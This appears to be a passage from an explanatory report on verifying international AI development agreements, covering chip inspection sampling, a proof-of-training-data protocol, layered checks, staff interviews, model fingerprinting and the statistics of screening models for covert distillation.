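Inspectors then examine a random sample of chips, checking serial numbers, the recorded hashes and signs of tampering. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and secretly uses 3,800 of them for a 30-day run of about 10²⁵ operations. A randomly chosen chip has a 3.8% chance of having taken part. If chips take a snapshot every ten days on average, a chip in the run has a 95% chance of holding at least one. Each inspected chip therefore has about a 3.6% chance of exposing the run, and

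chance of missing the run = (1 − 0.036)ⁿ

where *n* is the number of chips inspected. About 63 chips bring this down to 10%. Over a year that comes to roughly 770 chips, which agrees with Shavit's figure of 771. A run the size of GPT-3's, about a thirtieth as large, would take 24,300 inspections a year to catch, because so few of the chips would be involved.

Shavit's worldwide estimate assumes ten million chips, each three times as fast as Nvidia's H100. Catching any training run of about 10²⁵ operations would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The calculation counts only snapshots taken after a run passes the limit, so it covers only runs of at least twice the permitted size.

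The scheme can't cover chips that lack the necessary security features, and Shavit says that many of the hundreds of thousands of specialised chips sold by 2023 lack them. The scheme also doesn't stop anyone from copying a finished model and running it elsewhere. Its hardest unsolved problem is telling a genuine transcript from a forged one.

### Proof of training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, took up that problem. Rerunning the entire training would cost as much as the original run. It would also not give exactly the same weights, because of small variations in the hardware. Comparing the result with a separate run is no help either, since *SciCheck* (2026) points out that two honest runs from different random starting weights end in different but equally valid models. Their protocol therefore fixes the starting weights and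 tests samples of the transcript:

1. Before training, the developer calculates a hash of every text in the dataset and combines them into one number, the seed. A public formula turns the seed into the random starting weights and the order of the texts. The last texts in this order stay out of training, for comparison.
2. The developer trains the model and saves checkpoints at regular intervals.
3. The inspector recalculates the seed from the declared dataset. The starting weights must match it, and the last checkpoint must be the model under inspection.
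4. For each segment between two checkpoints, the inspector takes about 1% of the texts that the developer says it used there, and measures how well the model predicts them before and after.
5. The inspector looks for sudden jumps in the weights or in the model's general performance.
6. The inspector retrains any suspicious segments, plus a few random ones, and checks that the results come close to the declared checkpoints.

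The seed makes it hard to invent an innocent training history for a finished model. Changing a single character in one text changes the seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of all the texts. If a developer removed the forbidden texts from the declared dataset, the real checkpoints would not fit the new order.

Step 4 works because a model briefly remembers what it has just read. Choi and colleagues measure this with

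memorisation = average loss on the held-out texts − loss on the declared text

Suppose the average loss on the held-out texts is 3.00 at both checkpoints, while the loss on a declared text falls from 3.00 to 2.90. The declared text's memorisation rises from 0 to 0.10, as expected if the developer trained on it in that segment. If its loss instead stays at 3.00, the developer probably didn't train on it in that segment. The inspector compares many texts because a single text is weak evidence.

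The loss measurements take about 1.3% as much computation as the original training run. The inspector needs four sets of them, each covering 1% as many texts as the run, and measuring the loss on a text takes about a third as much computation as training on it (4 × 1% ÷ 3 ≈ 1.3%). Retraining takes additional computation, and the inspector must have hardware that can reproduce parts of the run.

Choi and colleagues tested these checks on a small GPT-2 model trained on 8.8 billion tokens, and also studied the memory effect in Pythia models. The checks detected a transcript that combined two runs, and another with artificial checkpoints made by averaging real ones. They could also detect that the developer had skipped some of the declared texts.

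Secret additions were harder to find. The loss measurements didn't detect any of them, because an inspector can't test texts that the developer hasn't declared. Retraining revealed them when the extra text made up 50% of a segment, or 5% if it was computer code, which differs from the rest of the data. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition in a few segments would go undetected, so the protocol can't yet detect copyright violations.

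It would probably miss covert distillation for the same reason. If the 800,000 samples used to train DeepSeek's student models again came to four billion tokens, they would make up 0.1% of a four-trillion-token training set. If they were spread evenly through training, that share would be a fiftieth of the smallest addition in the experiment.

The protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the model produces much of its own training text during training, so the developer has no complete dataset from which to calculate a seed. This matters more now than in 2023, because models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Composer 2 get much of their ability from reinforcement learning. Finally, the inspector sees the data, code and weights, which few states would allow. Choi and colleagues suggest using a shared, isolated computer, as Shavit does, but they don't develop a confidential version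 of the protocol.

### Several layers of checks

Since every method has gaps, later proposals combine several. Baker and colleagues describe six layers:

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep trustworthy records of what they run | A state may tamper with chips or distrust their maker |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | The strongest versions require redesigned hardware |
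| Sensors | Power meters and similar devices show whether the declared work accounts for all the chips' activity | Small violations can hide in the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | States use their own spies and surveillance | Other countries can't easily check the results |

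A full version of any one layer could in principle verify compliance, so a violator would have to defeat all six. If each of three layers caught 60% of violations and their failures were independent, 6.4% of violations would escape all three (0.4³). The layers are not fully independent, though, because a secret project with ten loyal employees could defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

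The technical methods for verifying agreements are not ready. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimated that most needed years of research, although physical access to data centres could often substitute for them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records all traffic entering and leaving a group of chips so that inspectors can check it later.

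Records from known data centres cannot reveal secret ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden chips to be the first reason inspections fail as dangerous training requires less hardware. The research group Epoch AI located facilities holding only 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, though it looked only for large facilities. Satellites reliably find sites with about 10,000 H100 chips or more. A site of that size could perform 10²⁴ operations in little more than a day, based on Shavit's figure for the H100's top speed. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban groups of more than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s would need about two years at full speed to perform the same number of operations.

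### Interviewing staff

The people who trained a model can give testimony that the model can't. An engineer knows whether the team used Claude's outputs and can say where the files are. Inspectors can interview engineers separately and compare their accounts, so a state that breaks an agreement has to rely on all of them to lie convincingly.

Interviews with researchers have a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets inspectors question staff at the sites they visit. Baker and colleagues would limit the questions to an agreed list, to protect other secrets. Scher suggests that the researcher's own country could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, though this might discourage honest answers. Scher also proposes offering whistleblowers rewards and asylum for their whole family.

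A larger team is much more likely to include someone who reveals a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of revealing a violation, there would be a 94% chance that at least one did (1 − 0.99²⁸⁷). For a team of 20, the chance would be 18%. Teams may shrink as AI takes over more of the research, which would weaken this layer of verification.

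Scher would fund research on lie detectors and use even unreliable results as a reason to investigate further. Baker and colleagues, however, decline to recommend developing better ones because governments could abuse them.

Baker and colleagues also raise the possibility of AI whistleblowers, meaning AI systems that work as engineers and are trained to report violations they are asked to help with. Such a report would be better evidence than a model's answer about its own origin, because an AI engineer can read the training code and data it is working on. The state could still retrain the model to remove this behaviour, but the staff who did so could report the retraining.

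### Matching a deployed model to a declared one

Fingerprints would be most useful for checking the promise to run only declared models. A state could let inspectors test and approve one model, then quietly deploy another. Arms inspectors have faced a similar problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes two Russian missiles, the SS-20 and SS-25, that looked identical from outside, although a treaty banned only the SS-20.

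If inspectors can read the weights on the running machines, they can compare the file's hash with the declared one. But a hash shows only whether two files are identical, and storing the same model at lower precision changes the hash completely. Comparing the weights themselves can still show that the running model descends from the declared one, or that a model supposedly trained from scratch descends from someone else's. It wouldn't show that a descendant is harmless, because a little fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour while leaving its weights almost the same.

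Without direct access to the weights, inspectors could rerun some of the model's work. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that Nvidia chips can reproduce a model's output exactly if the operator avoids one kind of operation and records the weights, hardware and software, how it divided the work between chips, and how many requests it processed together. If a state used an undeclared model for 2% of its recorded requests, rerunning 150 randomly chosen requests from the record would give a 95% chance of finding at least one mismatch (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). This assumes that the undeclared model's outputs differ from the declared one's and that the record includes every request, which network taps would help check.

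If inspectors had access only to a model's text, they would have to use the two-sample and identification tests used for commercial services. A state could defeat these tests by recognising the inspectors' requests.

The most useful fingerprint for detecting covert distillation is a mark that the teacher model's owner plants in the model's outputs after depositing the key with the inspecting body. Inspectors who have a state's training data could also search it for the mark, or for text that looks AI-written, as Scher suggests. If they found marked text, they would not have to determine how much of it affected the model, which is difficult.

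### Screening 200 models

Suppose inspectors screen 200 declared models for covert distillation, and two of them violate the agreement. The test catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of compliant models.

| | Models | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| In violation | 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Compliant | 198 | 9.9 | 188.1 |
| Total | 200 | 11.7 | 188.3 |

The inspectors should expect about 12 flags, of which about 2 are correct. A government that publicly accused the developer of every flagged model would be wrong about five times out of six. A flag's likelihood ratio is high, at 18 (90% ÷ 5%), but there are 99 compliant models for every violating one.

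A second test with the same error rates would leave about 2.1 of the 11.7 flagged models, and 77% of those would be in violation. These figures hold only if the second test's mistakes are unrelated to the first's. If the first test flagged compliant models because their web text contained many of Claude's answers, another test of style might flag half of them again. That would leave about 6.6 models, only a quarter of them in violation. Searching the training records or interviewing staff would be a better second step, because neither depends on how the model writes.

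The 90% figure also comes from models whose developers weren't trying to pass the test. If states prepared for the test and reduced the figure to 30%, inspectors would still flag about ten innocent developers but would catch an average of only 0.6 of the two violations. They would miss both about half the time (0.7² = 49%).
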